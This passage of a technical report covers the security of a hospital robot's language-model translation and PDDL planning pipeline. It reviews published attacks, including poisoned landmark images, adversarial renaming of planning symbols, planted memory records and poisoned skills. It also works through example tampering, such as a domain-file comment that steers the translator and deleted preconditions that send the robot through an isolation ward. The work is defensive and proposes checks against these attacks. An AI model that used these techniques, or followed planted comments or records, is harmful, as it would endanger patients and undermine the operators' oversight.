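| Finding the phrases (average overlap with the correct ones) | 94.4 | 96.6 | 93.1 |
| Translating the lifted sentence | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grounding a single phrase | 82.3 | 69.5 | 34.4 |
| Grounding every phrase in a request | 68.6 | 51.4 | 13.0 |
| Finished formula gives the right answer on both traces | 54.4 | 60.8 | 46.2 |

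In the last row, all the lifted formulas were correct to begin with, so the failures, which affected 39% to 54% of requests, arose when a model filled in the names. The warehouse is hardest because people's words often differ from the system's. For example, "glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become `wine_glass` and "long chair" `bench`.

Testing with two traces per request is not enough to show that the grounding is right. In the warehouse column, at most 13.0% of requests had every phrase grounded correctly, yet 46.2% of the finished formulas gave the right answer on both traces. Some formulas with wrong names probably passed, although part of the gap could come from comparing names too strictly.

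These tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and current models would probably do better. But Lang2LTL, which matches by embeddings, also lost a lot of accuracy on the same benchmark. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports that all of Lang2LTL's lifted formulas were correct, but once the formulas included names, 73.6% were correct for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue and 38.8% for the warehouse.

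GinSign's own method reached 98.3%, 93.4% and 95.0% after training on these settings. It chooses a predicate first and then considers only objects of the types that the predicate accepts, which rules out errors such as delivering a loading dock to a bench. This restriction wouldn't help with the hospital's errors, because the ward and the storeroom are both rooms, and `closed` and `locked` both apply to cabinets.

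English and colleagues also scored predicate choice separately. With only four to seven predicates to choose from, GPT-4o scored between 82.4% and 94.9%, while GinSign's small classifier scored 100%. The classifier's accuracy fell to between 83.1% and 92.7% on predicates withheld from its training, so a hospital should retest the matcher whenever it adds a predicate. These scores count all mistakes equally, so they don't measure how often the wrong predicate was a weaker one.

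Ordinary errors on this scale make an attack hard to spot from average accuracy. If a hospital has 40 places and every phrase for one of them starts mapping to the wrong key, average accuracy on a test set with the same number of phrases per place falls by only 2.5 percentage points. It is better to keep a list of real phrases for each place and predicate, with the key each should produce, and look at every answer that changes after an edit. This list checks the descriptions and keys, but the tests have to be checked another way.

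### Altered landmarks in LM-Nav

The closest experiment on poisoned landmarks used pictures rather than text. LM-Nav guides a robot outdoors using written instructions. Its map is a graph of viewpoints, each with two stored photographs. A language model lists the landmarks in an instruction, and CLIP, a model that gives images and text comparable embeddings, scores how well each viewpoint fits each landmark. The system then searches for a route with a high total score and little travel.

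*Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (Islam, Salman and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can edit the stored photographs. Changes too small for a person to see caused CLIP to match the photographs to different landmarks, while the instructions, the models and the route search stayed the same. The tests covered ten routes on a graph of 278 viewpoints and ten on a graph of 241, both built from data recorded by a robot.

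All 20 routes ended somewhere other than the intended destination. LM-Nav accepted the altered viewpoints as the intended landmarks 91.7% of the time on the larger graph and 79.9% on the smaller. The robot reached the attacker's chosen destination on 90% of routes on the larger graph but 30% on the smaller. Islam and colleagues attribute the failures to how LM-Nav adds up scores. An earlier landmark with a very high score could outweigh the final one, so the robot turned back towards it.

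The main lesson for a text table is that an attacker can redirect a robot by editing only the stored reference material, without access to the request or the model. The gap between 100% and 30% also matters, because making a robot go wrong is easier than choosing where it ends up, and an attacker only needs to make it go wrong to break a ban.

The percentages from LM-Nav don't carry over to Lang2LTL. Lang2LTL selects one entry for each phrase instead of adding up scores along a route, so the accident that saved seven routes on the smaller graph wouldn't occur. LM-Nav also has no separate location test, so the experiment corresponds to a changed description and doesn't cover a changed test. A person can read an altered description, whereas nobody could see the altered pixels.

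Islam and colleagues also found a way to detect the altered photographs. Adding a little random noise moved the embeddings of altered images much more than those of untouched ones, and a threshold on this difference gave 96.3% accuracy. They caution that the right noise level may vary between datasets. The method has no obvious counterpart for descriptions in ordinary English, because a phrase like "isolation ward" looks normal even in the wrong entry. Comparing the table with a saved copy works for both text and images, as long as the saved copy was correct.

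### Restricting the output to real places

Some systems have a language model write the identifier directly, and the model may invent one. G-DRAGON, an outdoor navigation system (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), arranges all valid identifiers, such as "Teaching Area-Building A", in a tree of possible continuations. Each time the model is about to write the next piece of an identifier, the system sets the probability of every piece that doesn't continue a valid one to zero, so the model can only write identifiers that exist in the map database.

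This guarantees that the entry exists, but not that it is the right one. Wang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 questions about some 300 buildings on a university campus.

| Method | Right building first, easy questions | Right building first, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, unrestricted | 87.8% | 67.7% |
| G-DRAGON's restricted method | 97.6% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o, unrestricted | 96.7% | 87.4% |

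The hard questions described a place by its purpose ("Find a place to eat") or mentioned a building to ignore. On a quarter of them, the restricted method's first choice was a real building but the wrong one. GPT-4o did much better without any restriction, which suggests choosing the right place depends more on the model's understanding than on valid output.

Restricting the model to valid identifiers can also hide errors. If a nurse asks for the dialysis unit and the hospital doesn't have one, an unrestricted model might write `dialysis_unit`, and the planner would report an unknown name. A restricted model has to pick a real room unless the list includes a "none of these" option. Operators should add that option and test it with places that don't exist. Even then, the restriction can't stop a poisoned entry, because that entry is on the list of valid identifiers.

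### Checking the instruction against the map

A system can also check, before planning, whether the map supports a request. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026) propose a framework for this in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*. A language model reads the instruction alongside a summary of the map and gives three scores from 0 to 1 for whether the instruction is ambiguous, whether it mentions something absent from the map, and whether it contradicts the map, for example by asking for the refrigerator in the bedroom. Fixed rules then determine whether the robot goes ahead, asks a question or refuses.

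The rules use a weighted average of the scores but also set a separate limit for each score. With the published weights, an instruction that scores 0.9 for a missing object and 0 for the other two problems averages 0.36. The robot would ask a question based on that average alone, but the separate limit makes it refuse.

The test used GPT-5.4-mini and 206 instructions for one simulated apartment. The main comparison was with a planner with the same model and access to the same map but no separate risk check.

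| Correct decisions or plans | With the risk check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about an ambiguous instruction | 87.8% | 58.5% |
| Refuses an instruction that contradicts the map | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Refuses an instruction about a missing object | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| Plans a multi-step task correctly | 42.6% | 65.6% |

The check improved two kinds of decision but lost a third of the correct multi-step plans. A hospital would therefore probably switch it off, so applying it only to requests that contain a ban or name a restricted place may be more practical.

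All of these scores assume the stored map is correct, so the check catches only some kinds of tampering. If someone adds a second isolation ward to the table, the instruction becomes ambiguous and the robot should ask which one the nurse means. If someone deletes the ward's entry, the robot should refuse. But if someone moves the ward's description to the storeroom, the map still contains exactly one isolation ward and the request appears valid. A changed location test will also pass unless the summary shows where each room is.

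### Comparing the tests with the building

An operator can find some faulty tests without a second map. A program takes points spread across the floor where the robot can drive and runs every room's test at each point. In most buildings, each point inside a room should belong to exactly one room. The changed test for `isolation` breaks this rule in two places:

| Real position | Tests that should return 1 | Tests that do return 1 |
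|---|---|---|
| Lab | `lab` | `lab` |
| Isolation ward | `isolation` | None |
| Storeroom | `storeroom` | `storeroom` and `isolation` |

The rule applies only to rooms. Other propositions, such as "the robot is within the wifi range" (an example from Tumova and colleagues), can legitimately overlap. The check also won't detect the change if an attacker swaps the tests for the ward and the storeroom, because every point still belongs to exactly one room.

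Finding a swap requires a map from a different source, such as the fire-safety officer's floor plan. For each room on that plan, the program takes several points in the middle and a few just inside each door, converts them to the robot's coordinates and lists every test whose result doesn't match the plan. The points near the doors can reveal a shrunken region. The second map must be independent in practice. If the installer drew the robot's regions from the same building database that produced the floor plan, an error in that database will appear in both.

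A map that the robot makes from its own observations can be wrong even if nobody has touched a file, which limits its value as a second source. The system in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* finds the things named in a request by running a vision-language model over earlier observations of the environment, so its results don't depend on a typed table. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested an attack on this kind of map. In a simulated home, they placed a sticker printed with the name of the object the robot was looking for. The robot stored the wrong label in its map and picked up the wrong item in 40 of 59 trials. In several cases it explored for some seconds, then came back for the sticker, relying on the stored label without checking it again.

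The result applies to one kind of vision system. The standard robot software in that experiment was not vulnerable. Iranmanesh and Liu added an image-and-text classifier, which the sticker fooled, to represent other robots that use one. They also kept only the 59 of 1,199 trials in which the robot could do all or nearly all of the task without the sticker. In a hospital, a swapped sign could mislead a robot that reads door signs. Comparing the robot's map with the table can still be worthwhile, because an attacker would have to change both the signs and the file in the same way to avoid a mismatch.

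A physical check settles questions that the files leave open. Someone takes the robot into a room, notes which tests return 1, and repeats this on both sides of each doorway. This also tests the conversion between the floor plan and the robot's coordinates, which a comparison of files leaves untested. Places that appear mostly in bans should be checked first, since ordinary deliveries never test them. For an isolation ward, that may mean waiting until the ward is empty or carrying in only the robot's positioning unit. Someone other than the installer who wrote the tests should do the check.

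A spot check shows only what a test returned at that moment. In Lang2LTL's design, the test can be any function of the robot's state, so it could in principle return 1 in the ward during an inspection and 0 there when the robot is carrying a load. The operator can prevent this by storing each region as a list of corner coordinates instead of program code. The result then depends only on the robot's position, and a reviewer can draw the region on the floor plan to see which room it covers.

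## Checking a shared PDDL domain file

One edit to the domain file can affect every delivery in the hospital, even if the worked examples and landmark table are correct. The file is harder to check than the other shared inputs because two programs read it for different purposes.

The translator reads the domain file as language and chooses a goal predicate based on names and comments. The preconditions and effects are in its prompt too, but it may not work out what they imply. The planner follows only the rules and uses names just to tell symbols apart. If someone replaced `delivered` with `p6` in the domain file and in every problem file, the planner would find the same plans.

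A change to the domain file can mislead either the translator or the planner while the other works normally. If someone rewrote the comment on `carrying` to recommend it for delivery requests, the translator might turn the nurse's request into the goal `(carrying samples)`. The planner would then return a plan that loads the samples and stops, although no rule in the file had changed.

### Three changes to the hospital's file

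Each change in the table adds or removes one precondition or effect. The new predicate `dispatched` also has the comment "use this for deliveries".

| Change | Goal the translator writes | Shortest plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | `(delivered samples lab)` | The five actions through the corridor and hall | The samples reach the lab |
| `load` also makes the new predicate `dispatched` true | `(dispatched samples)` | `load samples pharmacy` | The robot stays in the pharmacy with the samples on board |
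| `drop` no longer requires `robot-at` | `(delivered samples lab)` | `load samples pharmacy`, `drop samples lab` | The robot never leaves the pharmacy |
| `move` no longer requires `permitted` | `(delivered samples lab)` | `load samples pharmacy`, `move pharmacy isolation`, `move isolation lab`, `drop samples lab` | The samples reach the lab through the isolation ward |

Only the `dispatched` change alters the text of the goal. It works only if the translator follows the comment, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether translators do. A careful reader might notice that the lab is missing from `(dispatched samples)`.

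With the other two changes, the translator writes the right goal, so rereading the goal won't reveal the problem. The altered `drop` lets the planner mark the samples as delivered to any room from anywhere. Given that instruction, the real robot might put the samples down in the pharmacy or report an error, depending on its control software.

### Why plan validation accepts all three

A plan validator steps through a finished plan, checks that each action's preconditions hold, and confirms that the goal is true at the end. This can catch bugs in the planner, but it doesn't check whether the domain file is correct, because the validator takes the preconditions and effects from that same file.

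If the validator receives the two-action plan along with the altered `drop`, it accepts the plan because `drop` requires only `carrying` and the robot is carrying the samples. It accepts the trip through the ward because the altered `move` doesn't require permission, and it accepts the single `load` because that action makes `(dispatched samples)` true. The planner built each plan to satisfy these same rules, so the validator will accept it unless the planner has made a mistake.

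The check is no longer circular when the validator uses a different copy of the file. In *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines*, Vallati and Chrpa (2019) altered domain and problem files to see how planners would cope, but validated every plan against the original files. With the hospital's original file, the validator would reject `dispatched` as an unknown predicate. It would stop the two-action plan at `drop`, because the robot is not in the lab, and the four-action plan at its first move, because the ward has no `permitted` fact.

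The hospital could run this check on every plan before the robot moves. People and programs with access to the working file must not be able to change the validator's copy. The validator also needs its own copy of the site facts, because even the original rules would allow the trip through the ward if the facts included a false `(permitted isolation)`. After a legitimate update to the rules, the validator may reject good plans until someone reviews the update and replaces its copy of the rules.

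### Comparing the file with a trusted copy

If the working file and the trusted copy are identical, nobody has changed the working file. If they differ, the operator should compare them twice, once as plain text to find edited comments and once as parsed rules. The parsed comparison ignores comments and layout, and lists every predicate, parameter, precondition and effect that appears in only one file. It is especially useful when someone has also reformatted the file, because a text comparison would then mark almost every line.

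The number of differences reveals little about the danger. Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, define an "action reconstruction error" that counts the preconditions, added facts and deleted facts that appear in only one version of an action:

ARE(a, a′) = |pre(a) △ pre(a′)| + |add(a) △ add(a′)| + |del(a) △ del(a′)|

Here △ denotes the items that are in only one of the two sets. The altered `load`, `drop` and `move` each have an error of 1, the smallest a changed action can have. Oswald and colleagues also consider this a poor measure of quality, because some additions and removals don't affect what an action means.

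A supplier may legitimately rewrite the whole file, for example to make planning faster, and the list of differences is then too long to judge by eye. For this case, *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) offers a test of whether two domain files are functionally equivalent, meaning that both can solve the same problems for any set of objects, even with different plans. The tool uses a planner to find and remove redundant actions, then a constraint solver to look for a consistent one-to-one matching between the predicates of the two files. It took less than 43 seconds for each of the 75 benchmark comparisons, which were built from 13 competition domains.

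By this definition, neither the altered `drop` nor the altered `move` is equivalent to the original. If the hospital closed the lab to the robot, the original file would have no plan for delivering samples there, but both altered files would. D-VAL can't compare the file that adds the predicate `dispatched` with the original, because it requires both files to have the same number of atoms (predicates applied to variables). D-VAL also handles only simple typed files like the hospital's. It can't prove that two files differ if either has two actions with the same effects.

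A more serious limitation for a translation pipeline is that D-VAL matches predicates by their role in the rules and ignores their names. One of its worked examples matches Mystery, a competition domain with disguised names, to the undisguised version. Suppose someone swaps the names of the drug cabinet's two predicates, `closed` and `locked`, throughout the file. D-VAL should find the original and altered files equivalent, because it can match each predicate with the other. The translator would still write `locked` when a pharmacist wanted the cabinet locked, but the planner would only close the door.

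Oswald and colleagues use a less demanding test that works with an ordinary planner and validator. They use each file to find plans for a set of problems, then check whether those plans are valid under the other file. An invalid plan proves that the files differ, but they may still differ even if every plan is valid.

Running old plans through the new file would miss all three of the hospital's changes. Deleting a precondition can't break an old plan, because the plan passes through the same states and its actions need fewer facts. Adding `dispatched` can't either, because no action requires that fact to be false. Making plans with the new file and checking them against the old one does expose the altered `drop` and `move`, provided that the planner always returns a shortest plan. Otherwise it might return the five-action route, which is still valid. This check exposes `dispatched` only if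 it starts from the nurse's words, since the stored goal `(delivered samples lab)` still leads to the correct plan.

### Plans that must succeed and plans that must fail

A set of test plans can check a domain file without a second file to compare it with. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, describe the two kinds of plan needed. A positive plan must run to the end and reach its goal. A negative plan must fail at one particular action, after all earlier actions succeed.

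The hospital's five-step delivery is a positive plan. Its three distinct actions have seven preconditions in total, and the table gives one negative plan for each precondition. The negative plans all start with the robot and the samples in the pharmacy.

| Precondition | Plan that must fail | Where it must fail |
|---|---|---|
| `load` requires `robot-at` | `move pharmacy corridor`, `load samples pharmacy` | `load` |
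| `load` requires `item-at` | `move pharmacy corridor`, `load samples corridor` | `load` |
| `move` requires `robot-at` | `move corridor hall` | `move` |
| `move` requires `connected` | `move pharmacy lab` | `move` |
| `move` requires `permitted` | `move pharmacy isolation` | `move` |
| `drop` requires `carrying` | `drop samples pharmacy` | `drop` |
| `drop` requires `robot-at` | `load samples pharmacy`, `drop samples lab` | `drop` |

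Each plan breaks exactly one precondition, so deleting any one of the seven preconditions makes exactly one plan succeed. A plan that breaks two preconditions is a bad test. For example, `move corridor isolation` from the pharmacy would still fail after someone deleted `permitted`, because the robot isn't in the corridor.

In larger files, the operator can find preconditions that no test covers by deleting them one at a time from a scratch copy of the domain file, running all the tests after each deletion and restoring the precondition before deleting the next. If every test gives the same result without a precondition, someone could delete it from the working file unnoticed, so the operator should write another negative plan.

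This step matters because a domain file can pass every test and still be wrong. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher used 12 competition domains that earlier researchers had damaged by randomly adding or removing preconditions and effects. A conventional repair program from that earlier work looks for the smallest set of changes that makes every test plan behave correctly. It succeeded on every test, as its design guarantees, but its repairs included on average only 41% of the true corrections. Many injected errors therefore remained or were patched in some other way, without causing any test to fail.

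The seven negative plans never call a newly added action, so the operator should also compare the list of actions. The plans might also miss a conditional rule, such as a `move` that requires permission only when the robot is empty. A plan that loads the samples before trying to enter the ward would cover that case. Having the parser reject any file that uses features beyond `:strips` and `:typing`, which are all the hospital needs, also helps because those two don't allow "or" in a precondition.

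All seven plans and the five-action delivery still give the right results after the `dispatched` change because none of them checks that predicate. To catch the change, the test program should compare all the facts that are true after each action with a stored list. After `load samples pharmacy`, the comparison would show `(dispatched samples)` as an extra fact. It would also show missing effects, such as a `load` that no longer removes the samples from the pharmacy.

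### Names and comments

These tests would all pass if someone changed only the wording of the file, so names and comments need a separate review. The best evidence that wording matters is Obadinma and Zhu's *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026). They trained a small language model, Symbolic-Swapper, to rename the actions, predicates and objects in planning tasks so that a larger model would fail to plan. They rewarded the small model when the larger one failed, and gave it a further reward for names far in meaning from the originals. A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed task still had a solution.

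Obadinma and Zhu tested DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini on three easy tasks with four planning methods, using 250 instances in each condition. The table shows some of the results for DeepSeek-R1.

| Task and method | Original names | Random English words | Optimized names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door, single prompt | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock a door, model writes an optimization problem and code to solve it | 98% | 93% | 3% |
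| Go to an object, model sees the result of each action | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Stack blocks, single prompt | 89% | 56% | 33% |

The paper reports reductions of more than 70%, but across the 24 combinations of task, method and model, the drop ranged from 8 to 95 percentage points. Obadinma and Zhu trained Symbolic-Swapper on failures by DeepSeek-V3.2. The names it produced also worked against o4-mini, but usually less well.

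In most of these tests, a model had to plan from a description in ordinary language, whereas the hospital's translator reads PDDL and writes only a goal. The method closest to translation, in which the model writes an optimization problem, had the largest drop, but it still required the model to formalize the entire task. Obadinma and Zhu designed the attack only to cause failure and weren't concerned with whether a person would notice the strange names. The experiment is therefore good evidence that capable models rely on names when they interpret a planning task, but it doesn't measure how often a plausible name like `dispatched` would lead a translator to write the wrong goal.

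One follow-up test suggests a way to review names. When asked to work out what the disguised names meant, DeepSeek-R1 recovered most of the original meanings, and it planned well with the recovered names. So the model could infer meaning from the rules but often failed to do so while planning.

A reviewer can make a copy of the domain file with no comments and with neutral names such as `p1` and `p2`. An engineer or a language model then describes each predicate from the rules alone, and someone else compares the descriptions with the real names and comments. The only rule about `dispatched` is that picking an item up makes it true, so a reasonable description would be "someone has picked up this item", which conflicts with "use this for deliveries". Nobody seems to have tested this as a defence, but it takes very little time for a file with six or seven predicates.

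The operator can also measure the comments' influence by translating a fixed set of requests with and without them. If the goals are equally good without the comments, the simplest protection is to remove them before the file goes into the prompt. If the translator needs them, they need as much review as a precondition.

### Language models as reviewers

An early test suggests that asking a language model whether the domain file looks right is a poor substitute for most of this work. *TEXT2WORLD* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's judgement with that of human annotators on domain files that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written from descriptions. The judging model was right 55% of the time and found 45% of the errors. Its agreement with the annotators was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures would fit a sample as small as 40 files, half of them faulty,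 in which the model caught nine faulty files and wrongly flagged seven good ones.

The repair experiment by Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher shows that models have improved since then. They gave open-weight models a damaged domain file and asked which preconditions or effects to add or remove. The score, F1, combines the share of proposed changes that were correct with the share of true corrections that the model found. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 0.38, and the best model from 2025 scored 0.53. GLM 5.2, from 2026, scored 0.87 with extra reasoning, while the conventional repair program scored 0.49.

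GLM 5.2's repairs still satisfied only 82% of the test plans on average, and 6% in one domain. Showing models the test plans raised the best average to 92%, from DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its repairs also satisfied only 6% in that domain. The best F1 was lower with the plans than without them. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that long plans may overload the models.

A hospital should expect worse results on its own file for two reasons. The competition domains are public, so the models may have seen the correct versions in training. The instructions also told the models to infer from the names what each action should do, and the experiment left out a domain with deliberately misleading names. Hu and colleagues also removed such domains from their benchmark, so neither set of results covers an attacker who writes a persuasive name or comment.

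A recent model is still worth using to suggest lines for an engineer to check. It could well flag the missing `permitted`, because a predicate meaning "the robot may enter this room" is easy to connect with `move`. But the operator should run the tests even if the model finds nothing wrong.

Language models can introduce the same faults. Hu and colleagues examined files written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that most of the errors in meaning came from missing preconditions or effects. If a supplier used a model to draft the hospital's file, `permitted` could be missing from `move` without any attack.

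### Changes that slow or block the planner

Some changes to a domain file slow the planner's search but leave every finished plan correct. Vallati and Chrpa studied how an attacker could slow a planner down, partly because careless engineering produces the same faults. In one experiment, they added a useless action to each of five competition domains. In one domain, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the added action made a ball disappear from the planner's model. No valid plan could contain that action, because the goal required every ball to end up somewhere, but the planners still spent time exploring it.

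The tests covered five planners on 20 problems per domain, with a limit of 300 seconds each. In the ball-carrying domain, the planner LPG solved 35% fewer problems and took 34 times as long on average on those it could still solve. Most other slowdowns were between 1.1 and 12 times. Adding about 10% more irrelevant objects to the problem files had a milder effect, increasing running time by at most 57%. These planners date from 2018 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

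In the hospital, such an action would never appear in a plan, so plan validation would miss it even with a trusted copy. The parsed comparison would list it. A log of planning times is a useful backup, since a sudden rise right after a domain file update is a good reason to check what changed.

The same paper contains a condition that works well as an automatic check for missing preconditions, although Vallati and Chrpa introduced it for another purpose. Every parameter of an action must appear in at least one of that action's preconditions. The altered `drop` violates this condition because its room no longer appears in any precondition, but the altered `move` satisfies it because both of its rooms still appear in `connected`. The original ball-carrying domain also violates the condition, because its robot can move to any room, so a violation doesn't prove tampering.

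An attacker can also make the planner fail by taking options away. In *Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022), the attacker removed grounded actions, which are actions with all their names filled in, such as `move corridor hall`. In some competition domains, removing three out of more than 500 made 70% of the problems unsolvable for the Fast Downward planner. The hospital is even more fragile, because `move corridor hall` is on the only permitted route to the lab. Deleting the single site fact `(permitted hall)` would stop every delivery from the pharmacy to the lab, though staff would notice within minutes.

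### When no trusted copy exists

Many operators will discover that nobody kept a trusted copy. Old versions may still exist in backups, in the supplier's original delivery or in the translator's logs. If the pipeline puts the full domain file into every prompt, each logged prompt contains a dated copy. Comparing the oldest logged version with the current one will reveal any edit made in between, including changes to comments, but not an error that was already in the oldest version.

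The hospital needs a source for the rules that is independent of the domain file. An engineer who hasn't seen the file can write down each action's preconditions from the hospital's operating procedures, and ward staff can describe things the robot must never do, each of which becomes a negative plan.

Records of past deliveries are another source, and research on safe action models explains how to use them. An action model is the set of preconditions and effects that a domain file gives its actions. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, call a model M safe with respect to the real model M* if, for every state s and action a,

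pre_M(a) ⊆ s → (pre_M*(a) ⊆ s and a_M(s) = a_M*(s)).

A model M is safe if, whenever it allows an action, the real model allows it too and both predict the same resulting state. Any plan made with a safe model will therefore work in reality and pass through the states the planner predicted. A safe model may be so strict that the planner misses a plan that exists. If the hospital's original file is the real model, all three altered files are unsafe, because the altered `drop` and `move` allow actions that the original forbids, and the altered `load` produces a fact that the original does not.

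Algorithms can learn a safe model from records that list every action and the full state before and after it. The learner starts by treating every possible fact as a precondition of every action. Whenever the robot performs an action while some fact is false, the learner removes that fact from the action's preconditions. The remaining preconditions always include all the real ones and may include extra ones.

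The hospital can use this to look for deleted rules. If the robot has only entered permitted rooms, the learned version of `move` will still require `permitted`, and an engineer who compares it with the current file will see that the requirement is missing there. The learned version will also contain extra conditions. For example, every recorded move probably started from a permitted room, so the learner would require that too. If the hospital then closed the hall while a robot was in it, the robot would have no legal way out. Someone has to go through the extra conditions and decide which ones are real rules.

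Mordoch and colleagues assume that the records are complete and free of errors. This matters because a single recorded trip through the isolation ward would make the learner permanently drop `permitted` from `move`. The hospital should therefore use only records from before the suspected change. Actions with effects that occur only under certain conditions are harder to learn, because the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

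If two old copies disagree and nobody can yet tell which is right, the hospital can temporarily combine the preconditions from both, as long as the effects are the same. For example, if only one copy requires `permitted` for `move`, the combined file requires it too. Any state that satisfies the combined preconditions satisfies each copy's own, so every plan made with the combined file is valid under both copies. Some deliveries may fail because of an unnecessary condition, and engineers can use each failure to identify which condition to check next.

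## Controlling what the pipeline stores from its own past translations

An example library can pick up errors without anyone editing it if the pipeline adds its own translations. Storing them is still useful because small translators rely heavily on stored pairs that closely match the request, and writing those pairs by hand takes someone who knows temporal logic. The hospital's staff produce thousands of real requests a month. Saving the translations that users accept takes almost no effort, and the ones they correct are even more valuable because they show where the translator misread a local convention.

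Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, describe the same cycle in agents that learn from experience. For a request q, the agent retrieves similar records from its memory M, uses them as examples and produces a result R. If the task counts as successful, the agent stores the new pair:

M ← M ∪ {(q, R)}

In a translation pipeline, M is the example library and R is a formula. Anyone who types a request therefore writes part of a future example, and can also write its formula through a correction form.

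Even without a correction form, a correct translation can become a wrong example. Suppose a ward coordinator types "Visit the lab and avoid the isolation ward", then adds in a second message, "just on the way there". The translator correctly writes ¬isolation U lab. If the pipeline saves only the first message, it stores the request "Visit atom_1 and avoid atom_2" with the formula ¬atom_2 U atom_1. An attacker with write access to the library might add the same pair. Someone who can only submit requests could also produce it deliberately, and the log would contain only an ordinary request, a correct translation and a satisfied user.

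### One wrong pair over three months

The numbers in this illustration are invented. The hospital receives 200 requests a month to visit one place and avoid another, and each prompt contains four examples. The pipeline saves one in five of its translations of these requests, or 40 pairs, and replaces them all at the end of the next month. One of the 40 is the wrong "avoid" pair.

The 200 prompts have 800 places for examples, so if the retriever uses the 40 pairs equally often, each pair appears in 20 prompts. If the translator copies the error from the wrong pair in half of those, the pair causes ten wrong goals, and the pipeline saves two of them as new examples.

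| Month | Wrong pairs in the library | Prompts they reach | Wrong goals | Wrong pairs saved for the next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 40 | 8 |

The growth would be slightly slower in practice, because two wrong pairs sometimes appear in the same prompt. If the translator copied the error in only 10% of the prompts, the first month would produce two wrong goals and an average of 0.4 saved copies. The average would then fall to 0.16 and then to 0.06, so the error would probably die out.

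A short calculation gives the dividing line. Let k be the number of examples per prompt, u the uptake, c the share of correct translations that the pipeline saves, and w the share of wrong ones it saves. With n requests a month and few wrong pairs, the library holds about nc pairs. They share nk places, so each appears in k/c prompts. One wrong pair then causes ku/c wrong goals, and the number of new copies it leaves is

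m = k × u × w / c.

Copies multiply if m is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. In the table, m = 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 2.

If the pipeline saves right and wrong translations equally often, w and c cancel. Saving fewer translations then makes no difference, because it also removes the correct pairs that compete with the wrong one. A check helps if it is more likely to admit a correct translation than a wrong one.

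Adding permanent pairs that someone has checked also helps. With 120 of them beside the 40 saved pairs, each pair appears in only five prompts, and the wrong one produces half a copy of itself on average. If saved pairs never expire, the same threshold determines whether the share of wrong pairs in the library rises or falls, but the wrong pairs stay there even when their share falls.

### Why "the planner found a plan" is a poor test

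Saving every translation that led to a plan can store wrong translations, because many wrong goals are easier to solve than the right one. A weakened formula such as ¬isolation U lab or F lab has a plan whenever the correct goal has one.

The test can even admit wrong translations at a higher rate than correct ones. Suppose cleaners close the hall on one day in ten. On those days the correct goal has no plan, but F lab still has one that goes through the isolation ward. The pipeline would save 90% of the correct translations and all of those that had lost the ban, which is worse than choosing at random. In the *Planetarium* tests of GPT-4o, about three-quarters of the solvable problem files were wrong, and a rule that admitted every solvable file would have added them all to the library.

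A user's acceptance is only slightly better evidence. The nurse sees the samples arrive and presses "accept", but she doesn't see the robot's route back.

An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from a real success. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use a language model to distil successful tasks into skills. The attacker chose 15 records of successful tasks and attached notes to them, but couldn't change the recorded actions or the verdict on them. The notes attributed each success to a behaviour that had been right for that particular task. The agent tended to learn the behaviour as a general rule, without the conditions that had made it right.

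The tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three benchmarks and two systems for writing skills, Trace2Skill and AutoSkill. The attack succeeded most often at making the agent misjudge whether two sentences were paraphrases. With Trace2Skill, it succeeded 95.71% of the time on this task, and the agent's accuracy fell from 78.57% to 3.81%. With AutoSkill, it succeeded only 17.86% of the time. On data-analysis code, it succeeded 36.64% of the time with Trace2Skill and 30.56% with AutoSkill.

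This attacker had more power than someone who submits requests to the hospital's robot, because he could choose the records the agent learned from. An example library also doesn't distill its records, unless the hospital asks a model to turn saved pairs into written translation guidelines. But both the agent and the library can lose a condition, such as "just on the way there", so the pipeline should save either the whole exchange or none of it.

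The pipeline should also leave contributors' explanations out of what it stores. When Zhang and colleagues removed the attacker's notes in a test of logical inference with AutoSkill, accuracy rose from 24% to 96%, slightly above the 94% measured without an attack.

### How planted records last and spread

No published experiment seems to test a translation pipeline that stores its own output. The closest evidence comes from general-purpose agents with memory, which store prose instead of formulas.

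Srivastava and He tested whether such an agent retrieves planted "successes", using DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent, with GPT-4o. The attacker, who couldn't write to the agent's memory directly, supplied a document containing code that the agent ran. The code created a store of 100 ordinary records and ten planted ones, which recommended unsafe shortcuts and carried labels such as "validated" and "safe". For 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were planted, although planted records made up only 9% of the store.

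The paper argues that agents imitate such records, but the experiment counted only retrievals, so it doesn't show whether agents imitate the records they retrieve. The researchers also wrote both the planted records and the test requests. In a translation pipeline, an attacker would have to get each pair in through a request or a correction, since a translator has no reason to run code from a document.

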